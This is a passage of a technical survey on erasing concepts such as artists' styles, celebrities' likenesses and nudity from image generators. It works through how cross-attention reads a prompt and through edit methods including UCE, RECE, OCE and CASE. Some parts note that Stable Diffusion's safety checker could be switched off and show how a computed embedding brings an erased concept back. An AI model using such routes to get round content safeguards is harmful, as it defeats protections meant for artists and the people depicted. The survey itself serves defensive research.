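# Concept erasure in the cross-attention of image generators and vision-language models

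## How an image generator reads a prompt, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen concept and goes on producing everything else. A concept is anything that a prompt can call for and an evaluator can recognise in the resulting image. It may be an object, an artist's style, a person's likeness or a kind of content such as nudity. The field dates from 2023. By then many people were using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator whose code and weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. Users had found that they could get a passable imitation of an artist's work just by putting the artist's name in a prompt. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) set out to remove such abilities from the weights.

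Many methods edit cross-attention, the layers through which the words of the prompt affect the image. How those layers work and where they sit in the generator largely determine what such an edit can do.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a real image and adjusts the network to predict that noise by minimising ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy image at step t, c is the encoded prompt and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts until an image is left.

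*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) made denoising take much less computation by running it on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels at the end. It also used cross-attention to feed text into the denoising network. Stable Diffusion follows this design. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into an autoencoder that compresses and decompresses the image, the denoising network, and a text encoder.

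The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called a text embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give texts and pictures with similar meanings similar vectors. Each embedding can also carry information from other words in the prompt. In "a pack of blue roses", for example, the embedding of "roses" includes some information about "blue". *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) uses this property to edit models.

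The prompt steers every step, and the sampler exaggerates its influence. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler uses

ε(empty) + α × [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)]

with α greater than 1. The technique is called classifier-free guidance. The same arithmetic, with an unwanted concept in the place of the empty prompt, pushes the image away from that concept.

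### Inside one cross-attention layer

Take the prompt "a church in a meadow". Within the denoising network the half-finished image is a grid of regions, each with its own vector of features. From each region's features the layer computes a query, q. From each text embedding c it computes a key and a value, using two matrices that the network learned in training:

k = W_k c

v = W_v c

It then compares each region's query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

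attention = softmax(q · k)

output = attention × v

Implementations also divide q · k by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, to keep the scores from getting too large. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. If one region's query scores 2 against the key of "church" and 0 against the key of "meadow", and we ignore the other tokens, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The region then receives 0.88 times the church value plus 0.12 times the meadow value.

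The query represents what a region of the image looks like so far. The key determines how strongly the region attends to a token, and the value is the information the region receives from that token. Changing W_v alters this information but not the strength of the attention. Changing W_k leaves the information the same but alters how strongly each region receives it, which can also move its effect to another part of the image.

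Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these attention weights for Imagen, a Google generator. In an image of a bear and a bird, the regions that formed the bear attended mostly to the word "bear", and the layout settled in the early steps. They then held the weights of one image fixed while swapping a word in the prompt, and a lemon cake became another kind of cake with much the same structure. But values alone don't decide what gets drawn. The attention weights, which the keys help set, affect this as well as the layout. When the researchers held the weights of a bicycle image fixed through every step, a prompt for a car still produced a bicycle.

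The matrices W_k and W_v are convenient to edit because the keys and values they produce depend only on the text. Orgad and colleagues point out that neither varies with the diffusion step or the state of the image, so an edit to the matrices takes effect at every step of every image. The edit is also small, since in Stable Diffusion 1.4 these matrices sit in 16 layers and make up only 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

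The drawback comes from the same fact. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was there, while self-attention, in which image regions exchange information, contributed in both cases. Editing cross-attention therefore changes how the model responds to a word, but leaves in place much of what it uses to draw the object.

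Most leading generators now use joint attention instead, a design from Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. Text tokens and image regions form one sequence, and each kind has its own matrices, but they share a single pool of keys and values. *TIDE* (2026) and *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) give the formulas. Because information also flows from image to text, a word's key and value depend on the picture as well as the prompt beyond the first layer, so an editor can no longer target keys and values that depend only on text, as in cross-attention. Autoregressive generators produce an image token by token, much as a language model produces a sentence. The ones that Han, Gong and colleagues (2025) worked on in *VCE* have no cross-attention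 layers to edit.

### What counts as erasure

The goal of erasure, according to Kim and Qi, is that when a prompt includes the target concept (the one to remove), the model does not output an image typical of that concept. This goal does not cover indirect prompts, which evoke a concept without naming it. It also does not restrict what the weights still contain, so a method can meet it without removing any knowledge.

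Erasure also differs from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) make this distinction in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. Nobody can list the training images from which a model learned Van Gogh's style, so erasure targets the style rather than the data.

Another way to keep a concept out of people's pictures is to filter the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to train. Gandikota and colleagues ran versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests and counted the images in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417. Roughly halving the count is a small improvement for a full retraining, and removing another concept would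 require retraining again.

They can also check prompts before generation and images after it, which doesn't require removing any ability from the generator. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that replaced flagged images with black ones, but users could switch it off because the code was public. Checks are harder to bypass when users don't have access to the code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that refuses violating requests before they reach the generator, and a monitor that then checks the inputs and the finished image. On prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke violations, 1.09% still produced a violating image with one of the card's two models, and 1.41% with the other.

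Steering at run time is harder to classify. It leaves the weights unchanged and adds arithmetic at each step to push the image away from the unwanted concept. Gandikota and colleagues distinguish it from erasure because anyone who has the code can leave out the extra step. Kim and Qi count it as a third family of erasure methods, alongside fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and closed-form edits (new weights calculated directly from a formula). The broader usage does little harm as long as readers remember that steering's protection is in the code around the weights.

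Finally, a system can refuse by telling the user that it will not make the picture. An erased generator normally doesn't do this, because it has no way to send a message and turns noise into an image whatever the prompt. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) erases an artist by tying the artist's name to the keys and values of an anchor concept, a harmless stand-in such as "art". Someone who types "a church in the style of Van Gogh" should then get a church in some generic style, with no notice that the system withheld anything. Because of this substitution, the user can't tell an erased style from one the model never learned, and a tester has to judge the pictures because there are no refusals to count.

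### "Refusal" as a name for substitution

The literature nonetheless calls this "refusal", which is bound to confuse readers who know the term from chatbots. *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation*, an early and visible example by Dong, Guo and colleagues from the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, defines a refusal as a technique that confines what a model can output. The paper sorts earlier work into dataset filtering, small perturbations that protect artists' images from imitation, machine unlearning (including ESD, the method from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*) and refusals during inference. The last group includes both classifiers that act on the finished image and guidance that changes the image, so a black square and an unannounced substitute both count as refusals.

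Their own method, ProtoRe, works in cross-attention. It takes prompts that express the unwanted concept, encodes them with CLIP and combines them into one prototype embedding. During generation each layer computes a key and a value for the prototype as well as for the user's prompt, works out what the prototype would contribute to each region, and subtracts it:

refined output = output − σ × (output for the prototype)

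where σ sets the strength. An image still comes out, and no statement of refusal comes with it.

To test ProtoRe, Dong and colleagues took ten easily recognised kinds of object, generated 500 images of each, and ran a standard image classifier over the results. The classifier found the requested object in 83.8% of images from unedited Stable Diffusion and 9.5% with ProtoRe. Nearly all of the remaining detections were churches, which the classifier still found 85.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 1% for the other nine classes. The proposed explanation is that a church fills almost the whole frame, so a subtraction of ordinary strength does not change the image enough. ProtoRe also affected concepts it should have left alone. Accuracy on the nine other classes fell from 83.8% to 74.3% on average, and to 56.6% when the target was the tench, a fish.

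The same experiment tested a very simple alternative: adding "without" and the object's name to the prompt. This lowered overall detection only from 83.8% to 82.9%, and detection of the tench rose. Replacing the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the object's name lowered detection to 25.6%. This method excludes the object arithmetically, so the model doesn't have to parse a negation. The comparison is slightly biased against the "without" method, since the prompt asked for an object and then excluded it.

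Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tried requests that make sense, such as a rural highway with no ambulance on it. They paired each with a prompt that does want the ambulance and ran such pairs on six generators. In the part of the study that people rated, which covered FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, the excluded thing was still visible in 87.3% of the images. Their automatic score subtracts the concept's presence under the negated prompt from its presence under the positive one, so that perfect obedience scores 1. The three open-weight models reached at most 0.038, and GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image about 0.09. These absolute scores deserve some distrust, because human raters saw a full success in 6.2% of cases where the metric saw one in 0.5%. But the raters' own verdict is bad enough. (OpenAI's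 newer generators were not among the six.)

The cross-attention formulas may partly explain this. The word "ambulance" supplies its key and value to the layer even when "no" precedes it, and only the text encoder can weaken them. This explanation is incomplete, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image come from joint-attention families and also do badly. Whatever the full explanation, removing a concept reliably requires changing the computation or the weights, not just the wording of the prompt.

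### The first edits and the usual measurements

The first edits of this kind changed what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open, and did not erase concepts. Given "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses", TIME, the method of Orgad and colleagues, computes new matrices that map the embeddings of the first prompt close to the keys and values of the second. The edit takes about 0.4 seconds, and afterwards a request for a vase of roses produces blue ones. ESD, which appeared in the same month, March 2023, erased concepts by fine-tuning. Gandikota and colleagues presented the erasure as permanent, so that even a user with access to the weights could not circumvent it. Two years later, Kim and Qi devoted a full section of their survey to attacks that get around erasure.

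Later in 2023, *Unified Concept Editing* (UCE) combined the two lines of work. UCE is a closed-form edit like TIME, but its formula also covers erasure and takes a preserve set, a list of concepts whose keys and values the edit should leave unchanged.

Most papers since then report some version of the following numbers.

- **Classifier detection rate:** the share of images in which an automatic classifier still finds the target concept. Lower is better after erasure.
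- **CLIP score:** how closely an image matches its prompt, by the distance between their CLIP vectors. Higher is better.
- **FID** (Fréchet Inception Distance): how far a large set of generated images differs, statistically, from a set of real ones. Lower is better.

Researchers usually compute CLIP score and FID on a broad set of everyday captions, so these metrics can miss damage to concepts close to the target. After TIME's edits, FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and CLIP score barely changed, from 31.24 to 30.88. Orgad and colleagues also tested prompts for related concepts that each edit should leave unchanged, such as cats after an edit that turns dogs green. On these prompts, the share of correct images fell from 90.1% to 68.3%.

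## Computing new key and value matrices from a formula

TIME's edits damage related concepts because of the formula it uses to compute the new matrices, and most closed-form methods since then revise that formula to fix the problem.

### From TIME to UCE

Write c for the text embedding of a token in TIME's plain prompt ("a pack of roses") and c* for the embedding of the matching token in the detailed one ("a pack of blue roses"). For each key or value matrix W_old, TIME looks for the new matrix W that minimises

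Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

The sum over tokens pulls the new output for plain "roses" towards the old output for blue ones. The λ term adds up the squared changes to all the entries of the matrix, so a larger λ keeps W closer to W_old. Everything here is quadratic in W, so there is a single best answer and no need for training:

W = (Σ W_old c* cᵀ + λ W_old) (Σ c cᵀ + λ I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix.

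The weakness is that the penalty treats all directions in the embedding space alike. A change that spoils "teacher" costs no more than an equally large change that affects no prompt anyone would write. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes doctors female and may do the same to teachers. Their remedy is to name the concepts that matter. With p for the embedding of a concept in the preserve set, UCE minimises

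Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

where c now stands for a target concept and c* for its anchor.

This version has a technical problem. The solution requires inverting a matrix built from the embeddings, and the inverse may not exist if there are fewer preserved embeddings than dimensions (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4). Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one artificial preserved vector along each axis of the embedding space. Together these vectors, scaled by λ, amount to exactly TIME's penalty, so UCE with an empty preserve set is TIME. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write the penalty out as a separate term, and that form is the easiest to work with:

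Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

To solve it, set the derivative with respect to W to zero:

Σ (W c − W_old c*) cᵀ + Σ (W p − W_old p) pᵀ + λ (W − W_old) = 0

Collecting everything that contains W on one side gives

W = W_old A N⁻¹

A = Σ c* cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ + λ I

N = Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ + λ I

A and N differ only in that A has c* where N has c. If there is nothing to erase, they are equal and W is the old matrix.

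The factor A N⁻¹ contains only text embeddings, so the same factor works for W_k and W_v in all 16 cross-attention layers. This is why the whole edit takes less than a minute. For an embedding x, the edited model computes exactly the keys and values that the original model would compute for A N⁻¹ x. A UCE edit is therefore equivalent to applying one fixed linear map to the text embeddings just before they enter cross-attention. Since A N⁻¹ normally has an inverse, the edit rearranges the information in the matrices without discarding any of it.

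With a single target, the effect on any embedding x takes a simple form:

W x = W_old x + s(x) · W_old (c* − c)

s(x) = cᵀ N⁻¹ x

Every embedding's output moves in the same direction, which runs from the target's old output to the anchor's. The number s(x) is how far the output moves, as a fraction of the distance between those two outputs. A perfect erasure would have s = 1 for the target's name and every other way of evoking it, and s = 0 for everything else.

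### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers and three embedding dimensions. The target's name has the embedding (1, 0, 0), the anchor (0, 1, 0), and an indirect phrase for the target (0, 0, 1). W_old has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0), which are its outputs for these three embeddings. The indirect phrase produces nearly the same output as the name, although their embeddings are orthogonal. A neighbouring concept has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the old output (1.34, 0). The penalty λ is 0.1.

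| Input | Before the edit | Empty preserve set | Neighbour in the preserve set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.19, 0.81) |
| Indirect phrase | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) | (1.74, −0.84) |
| Neighbour | (1.34, 0) | (0.61, 0.73) | (1.20, 0.14) |

With an empty preserve set, the name's output moves 91% of the way to the anchor's, and only the penalty stops it from moving all the way. The indirect phrase's output doesn't move, because s(x) depends on the overlap between embeddings, and the phrase's embedding doesn't overlap with the name's. The neighbour's embedding does overlap, so its output moves 73% of the way, which is unintended.

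Adding the neighbour to the preserve set mostly restores it but slightly weakens the erasure of the name. It also leaves the indirect phrase with a stronger target component than before the edit, because the neighbour's embedding is 0.8 times the name's plus 0.6 times the phrase's. If the name moves towards the anchor and the neighbour stays roughly where it was, the phrase must move the opposite way.

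No other matrix scores better on the stated objective than the one the formula gives. But the objective trades off erasing the name against preserving the listed concepts, so the new matrix may not erase the name completely or preserve those concepts exactly. For embeddings on neither list, the only guarantee is a limit on the total change to the matrix. The indirect phrase in the toy example is an extreme case, because real paraphrases usually share something with the name. How much they share has to be measured.

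When a concept spans several tokens, UCE computes the edit by matching the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor. In an actual prompt, each token's embedding also carries information from other words, so "church" in "a church in a meadow" has a different embedding from "church" alone, and "meadow" may carry some information about the church. The edit affects these embeddings only to the extent that they overlap with the target embedding used in the formula.

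### How well the basic edit works

UCE nonetheless did well on ordinary prompts. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, with an empty preserve set. On average, an image classifier found the erased object in 78.2% of images before the edit, 2.6% after UCE, and 12.6% after the variant of ESD that trains the layers outside cross-attention. The difference was clearest for churches. ESD often removed the crosses and tinted windows but left the building, so the classifier still found a church in 54.2% of images, compared with 8.4% for UCE.

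Accuracy on the nine other classes was 79.8% after UCE, slightly above the original 78.2%, while ESD lowered it to 63.2%. The UCE result looks better than the toy example would suggest, but this is a weak test of interference because classes such as chain saws, French horns and golf balls are not close neighbours.

The paper's experiments on gender bias are a better test of the preserve set. They use the same formula, but the desired output is the profession's own output plus adjustable amounts of words such as "male" or "female". A loop generates images, adjusts the amounts, and moves each profession to the preserve set once its images are balanced. Averaged over 35 professions, the relative deviation from an even split was 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 after TIME, 0.31 after TIME with the preserve term added, and 0.22 after UCE. The preserve term alone therefore accounts for more than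 half of UCE's advantage over TIME.

The list has to be long, though. When the researchers erased ten artists, interference with artists on neither list nearly disappeared only once the preserve set contained about 500 names. (Image quality also collapses if a single edit erases several hundred artists.)

### RECE: repeating the edit

Typing the erased name into a UCE model produces unrelated pictures. Gong and colleagues showed that this does not mean the concept has gone. They looked for another embedding, c′, that would make the edited matrices produce the keys and values that the original matrices had produced for the name. Because keys and values are linear in the embedding, this search is also a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

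minimise Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + μ ‖c′‖²

The sum runs over all the key and value matrices. When the researchers fed the resulting vector into the edited model, the erased concept came back.

The RECE method uses this vector as the next target. It applies UCE, computes c′, erases c′ with the same formula, and repeats. The μ term keeps c′ short. Erasing a short vector changes the model little, so the term limits the damage from each round. Without it, the model had trouble producing good images of unrelated things.

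In the toy example, starting from the edit with the empty preserve set and taking μ = 0.1, the search returns c′ ≈ (0.06, −0.05, 0.98), which is almost exactly the indirect phrase. Erasing c′ moves the phrase's output from (0.9, 0) to (0.08, 0.91), as intended. It also moves the neighbour's output from (0.61, 0.73) to (0.09, 1.32), leaving hardly anything of the original. The search works this well because the toy example has only one other route to the target. With 768 dimensions there can be many, and each round of RECE closes one.

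Gong and colleagues tested the method mainly on nudity, using three rounds. The edit takes about three seconds. On the 4,703 prompts of the benchmark of inappropriate requests, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Many of these prompts never name the concept, so the result suggests that erasing c′ affects phrases people type as well as computed vectors. General quality fell slightly, with the CLIP score on everyday captions going from 31.33 originally to 31.26 after UCE and 30.95 after RECE.

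The damage grows quickly when there are many targets. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to erase the likenesses of 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. After RECE had erased all 100, a face recogniser identified none of them, but it also identified only 21.8% of the images of 100 other celebrities, down from 97.5%. The FID on everyday captions reached 140, compared with 28 for UCE. A test that covers only the erased people would miss this damage, because a model that can no longer draw recognisable people would get a perfect score.

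### Double projections: keeping the preserve set fixed

RECE extends the erasure to more embeddings. The opposite repair is to protect the preserve set better. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a paper at the CVPR computer-vision conference, start with a theorem about why UCE disturbs concepts that it has instructions to preserve. In the notation above, the movement of a preserved embedding p relative to the movement of the target is

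s(p) / s(c) = (cᵀ N⁻¹ p) / (cᵀ N⁻¹ c)

If p and c remain correlated after the weighting by N⁻¹, the output for p must change. Least squares minimises the total error, so the new matrix needn't reproduce any particular preserved output, just as a regression line needn't pass through any particular data point. In the toy example, the ratio is 0.8 with an empty preserve set and still 0.17 when the set includes the neighbour.

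Zhang and colleagues replace the preserve term with a strict condition: the change to the matrix must be zero on every preserved embedding. Let u be the part of the target's embedding that is perpendicular to all the preserved ones. For one target, the solution is

W = W_old + W_old (c* − c) uᵀ / ‖u‖²

Since u is perpendicular to each preserved p, uᵀp is zero and the output for p stays the same. For the target, uᵀc equals ‖u‖², so its output becomes equal to the anchor's. This is one of the two projections in the method's name, and the other constructs the anchor. The user can supply several harmless concepts instead of one, and the method takes the point in their span closest to the target, which generally keeps the change small. The main experiments used only one concept per target, such as "temple" for church, "stick" for chain saw and "cucumber" for tench.

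Because the formula divides by ‖u‖², a target close to the span of the preserved concepts makes u short and the change to the matrix large outside that span. In the toy example, the name moves exactly to (0, 1) and the neighbour stays exactly at (1.34, 0), but the indirect phrase moves from (0.9, 0) to (2.23, −1.33), further in the wrong direction than under UCE. If the target lies within the span, u is zero and no edit is possible. For long preserve lists, Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest protecting only the main directions of the list, and they prove a bound on how far the listed concepts can then move.

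The experiments used the same ten object classes as the UCE paper, but merged labels that are hard to tell apart, such as "cassette player" and "tape player". With the merged labels, the unedited model scored 85.9%.

| Method | Erased class still found | Drop on the nine preserved classes |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

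The averages overstate UCE's difficulty with erasure, because golf balls, which it still produced 56% of the time, account for 5.6 of its 7.8 points. The original UCE paper reported 0.8% for golf balls. The setups differed in several ways, including the choice of anchor ("sphere" in this comparison), so a UCE score depends on the setup as well as the formula. Double projections have a broader advantage in preservation. When the target was the church, UCE lost 15.1 points on the other classes and double projections lost 6.1. When it was the cassette player, UCE lost 20.8 and double projections lost 3.3. The two methods were closer on five artists' styles. UCE scored 14.5% on the erased style and dropped 1.1 points on the others, while double projections scored 11.7% and dropped 0.5.

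Zhang and colleagues trace the drop to the text encoder, which adds a vector to each token for its position in the prompt and then mixes tokens through self-attention. The theorem does guarantee exact preservation, but only for the listed embeddings, and the vectors that reach cross-attention from a user's prompt rarely match those exactly.

### OCE: rotating the keys

All the edits so far add something to the old matrix. Sun and colleagues argue that addition is the problem because it simultaneously changes the direction of the matrix's columns, their length, and the angles between them. They base this on a small experiment in which scaling the matrices by half left a cat recognisable, while rotating them changed it. Their method, Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), replaces W_old with P W_old, where PᵀP = I. This restricts the edit to rotations (and, strictly, reflections), which change the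 columns' directions but preserve their lengths and the angles between them.

The simplest version keeps UCE's two aims. Let X contain, as columns, the old outputs for the target concepts and the preserve set. Let Y contain the outputs they should have, which are the anchors' for the targets and the unchanged ones for the preserve set. The task is to minimise ‖P X − Y‖² over all rotations P. Statisticians know this as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Schönemann solved it in 1966. A rotation doesn't change the length of anything, so ‖P X‖² is the same for every P and the only part that matters is the match between P X and Y. The best match comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretching along the axes and another rotation:

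Y Xᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

P = U Vᵀ

In effect, the solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretching.

When there are many targets, exact instructions for each begin to conflict. OCE then treats all the targets' outputs as one subspace and the anchors' outputs as another, and searches for a rotation that keeps the target subspace inside the anchor subspace. Preservation still works vector by vector, covering a list of neighbouring concepts and an average over the tokens of some 30,000 everyday captions. That average takes three seconds to compute and can be reused for every later edit. Sun and colleagues edited only W_k in their experiments.

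Their main result comes from erasing 100 celebrities, with the generic word "celebrity" as the anchor for all of them. Before erasure, the face recogniser identified these people in 99.2% of the original model's images.

| Method | Erased people still recognised | Other people recognised | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2.1 s |
| RECE | 0% | 21.8% | 25 s |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% | 1,800 s |
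| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% | 5.0 s |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 4.3 s |

MACE combines a closed-form edit with small trained add-ons for each concept, and SPEED is another closed-form editor. OCE performs far better than UCE and slightly better than SPEED. Only part of its lead comes from the rotation. The plain vector-by-vector version left 7.6% of the erased people recognisable, which is worse than SPEED, and the subspace objective reduced this to 3.4%. Dropping the caption average raised it to 6.7%. A stronger weight on erasure lowered the figure to 2.0% but also lowered recognition of the other people to 89.7%.

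The 100 people in the column for other people were the preserve set, so their scores show how well OCE preserves people on its list. The scores don't show how well it preserves celebrities who were left off. The FID on everyday captions, 18.3 for OCE and 28.1 for UCE, is some reassurance about prompts in general.

### Can a rotation reach the anchor?

Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz (2026), in *STAGE*, raise a geometric objection to OCE. A rotation preserves distances, so the outputs for "church" and "temple" are as far apart after the edit as before. It therefore can't move the target's output onto the anchor's and leave the anchor's in place. In the toy example, a quarter turn moves the target's output from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, but also moves the anchor's from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). A reflection can swap the two, but then the anchor's name starts producing the target.

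The argument is sound. Sun and colleagues don't claim an exact match, and they list among OCE's limitations that results may land in an intermediate region instead of on the anchor. This may not matter much if the only aim is that nobody recognises the erased person. When Sun and colleagues replaced the anchor "celebrity" with "car", recognition of the 100 erased people rose only from 3.4% to 4.5%, though it's hard to believe that the edit mapped faces precisely onto cars. The objection matters when someone cares what appears in the target's place, or needs the anchor to keep working.

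STAGE drops the requirement to preserve distances. It takes many pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept word, such as a clock "crafted from wood" and the same clock "crafted from metal", and finds the 16 directions (out of 768) that best capture the differences. It then fits a correction

T(x) = x + N Dᵀ x + n₀

where D contains those 16 directions and the matrix N and the constant shift n₀ come from least squares. (This N is unrelated to the one in UCE's formula.) A penalty keeps the anchors and the empty prompt close to where they were. Such a map can merge two points, which a rotation never can.

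Dziekan and colleagues compared the three approaches on TRELLIS, a generator of three-dimensional objects that also reads prompts through cross-attention. Their score, which combines forgetting and preservation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 66.7 for STAGE, 53.2 for OCE and 47.5 for UCE. OCE removed the target more often than UCE for shapes, materials and objects, but only 30.0% of its results were recognisable as the anchor, compared with 33.7% for UCE and 54.9% for STAGE. This pattern is relevant to the objection because it is what one would expect if rotations lead away from the target without reaching the anchor.

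Dziekan and colleagues didn't test OCE quite as Sun and colleagues designed it. They gave none of the methods a list of neighbouring concepts to preserve, and they applied OCE to the values, which worked much better than the keys on this generator. They also designed the score themselves. The geometry carries over to images, but the ranking may well not.

### PURE: describing the target by what the model draws

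None of these repairs fixes the underlying problem with indirect phrases. UCE, double projections and OCE all describe the target through the text embeddings of its name or of a few prompts containing it. RECE finds further embeddings, one at a time. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (ICML 2026) addresses paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it, which get past edits based on names. Its method, PURE, instead represents the target by the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the model is drawing it. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) renamed the method CASE in a later version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, which contains the detailed results.

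CASE starts with six short prompts, such as "Van Gogh", "painting by Van Gogh" and "style of Van Gogh". It generates from each prompt with ten different noise patterns for ten steps. At every step and in every layer it records the cross-attention output, averaged over the image regions. This yields 600 vectors per layer. A singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of their variation, and these directions span the "forget" subspace. The same procedure on prompts for concepts to preserve gives a "retain" subspace. With P_F and P_R for the projections onto the two, each layer's matrices become

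W_new = E W_old

E = I − P_F (I − P_R)

Read from right to left, I − P_R removes the components used by the retained concepts, P_F selects the part of the remainder that belongs to the target, and the subtraction deletes that part. E is the closest matrix to one that only deletes the forget subspace, among all matrices that leave the retain subspace unchanged. The formula has no anchor, so nothing specific replaces the target's contribution.

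A cross-attention output is a weighted mixture of values, so if the attention weights are held fixed, deleting a direction from every value also deletes it from the output. CASE applies the same operator to W_k as well, but the algebra gives less support for this step because the recorded outputs are mixtures of values and contain no keys.

E multiplies W_old from the left, so it acts on keys and values after the model has computed them. It therefore changes phrases with similar values in similar ways, however different their embeddings are. In the toy example, the forget direction is (1, 0), and deleting it takes both the name and the indirect phrase to (0, 0), which no edit based on the name's embedding alone achieved. It also takes the neighbour to (0, 0), because the neighbour and the target use the same direction. For the same reason, if the neighbour is in the retain set, E becomes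 the identity and the edit does nothing. This overlap is unavoidable with only two output dimensions, but real layers have hundreds, so the target and its neighbours can differ in some of them.

To test whether the new description generalises, Moon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the six target prompts from prompts for other concepts, using either text embeddings or cross-attention outputs. They then tested both versions on more varied prompts for the target. The text version recognised 12% of them and the activation version 66%. With only six recorded vectors, the activation version still reached 64%, so the number of vectors doesn't explain the difference. Recall alone is incomplete evidence, because a classifier that accepts too many prompts also has high recall, but the researchers found a difference in actual erasure too. When they built the CASE edit from text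 embeddings, a detector still found the target in 39.2% of images, compared with 13.9% when they used activations. Related concepts fared about equally well, at 61.3% and 60.6%.

When the activations came from one denoising step instead of ten, the target still appeared in 74.1% of images, so a single step is not enough to characterise a concept.

Moon and colleagues then compared CASE with other methods on a benchmark with 10,000 prompts per target. How CASE compares with UCE depends on the kind of concept. Each cell shows the rate at which a detector found the target, followed by the rate for nine related concepts that should have survived.

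| Kind of concept | Original model | UCE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 65.5% / 63.6% | 37.2% / 14.0% | 20.7% / 60.1% |
| Cartoon characters | 85.5% / 66.3% | 1.1% / 48.2% | 7.7% / 59.8% |
| Celebrities | 68.5% / 62.1% | 0.2% / 47.4% | 10.2% / 60.7% |

For styles, CASE removes the target more completely and preserves more of the rest, while UCE drastically degrades the other styles. For characters and celebrities, UCE removes the target more completely, but CASE still preserves more of the rest. CASE has the better combined score in all three categories when adversarial prompts and image quality are included, but someone who mainly wants a particular face never to appear might reasonably prefer UCE.

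UCE's near-zero rates for characters and celebrities also fit poorly with the paper's premise, since they should be much higher if paraphrases consistently got past edits based on names. But the benchmark's prompts vary the wording around a concept, and the appendix describes them as direct prompts. They are therefore not a clean test of phrases that leave the name out, and the premise may still hold for those. It also looks more plausible for styles, where UCE left more than a third of the images unaffected.

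CASE still needs a list of concepts to keep, called the retain set. When Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu with an empty retain set, the edit removed Pikachu almost completely but also removed many other cartoon characters. As they enlarged the retain set, the other characters recovered and Pikachu gradually returned, though more slowly than with an edit built from text embeddings. They call the retain set essential and suggest that future methods build it automatically, for instance by searching for concepts whose activations are close to the target's.

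## Trained and run-time interventions, and whether keys or values carry a concept

Closed-form edits take seconds, but someone must first describe the target concept and usually the concepts to keep. Training needs less description because it can adjust the weights by comparing the network's predictions with and without the target in the prompt. Run-time methods leave the weights unchanged and modify the keys, values or output of cross-attention during image generation. Because these methods intervene at different points in the same layer, comparing them gives some evidence about which part of the layer a concept depends on.

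### ESD-x: guidance in reverse

ESD, the fine-tuning method from 2023, uses classifier-free guidance backwards. It computes a step from the empty prompt's prediction away from the target's, and trains the network to make the result its normal prediction for the target. With ε₀ for the frozen original and ε_θ for the copy in training, it minimises

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − [ε₀(z_t, t, empty) − η (ε₀(z_t, t, c) − ε₀(z_t, t, empty))]‖²

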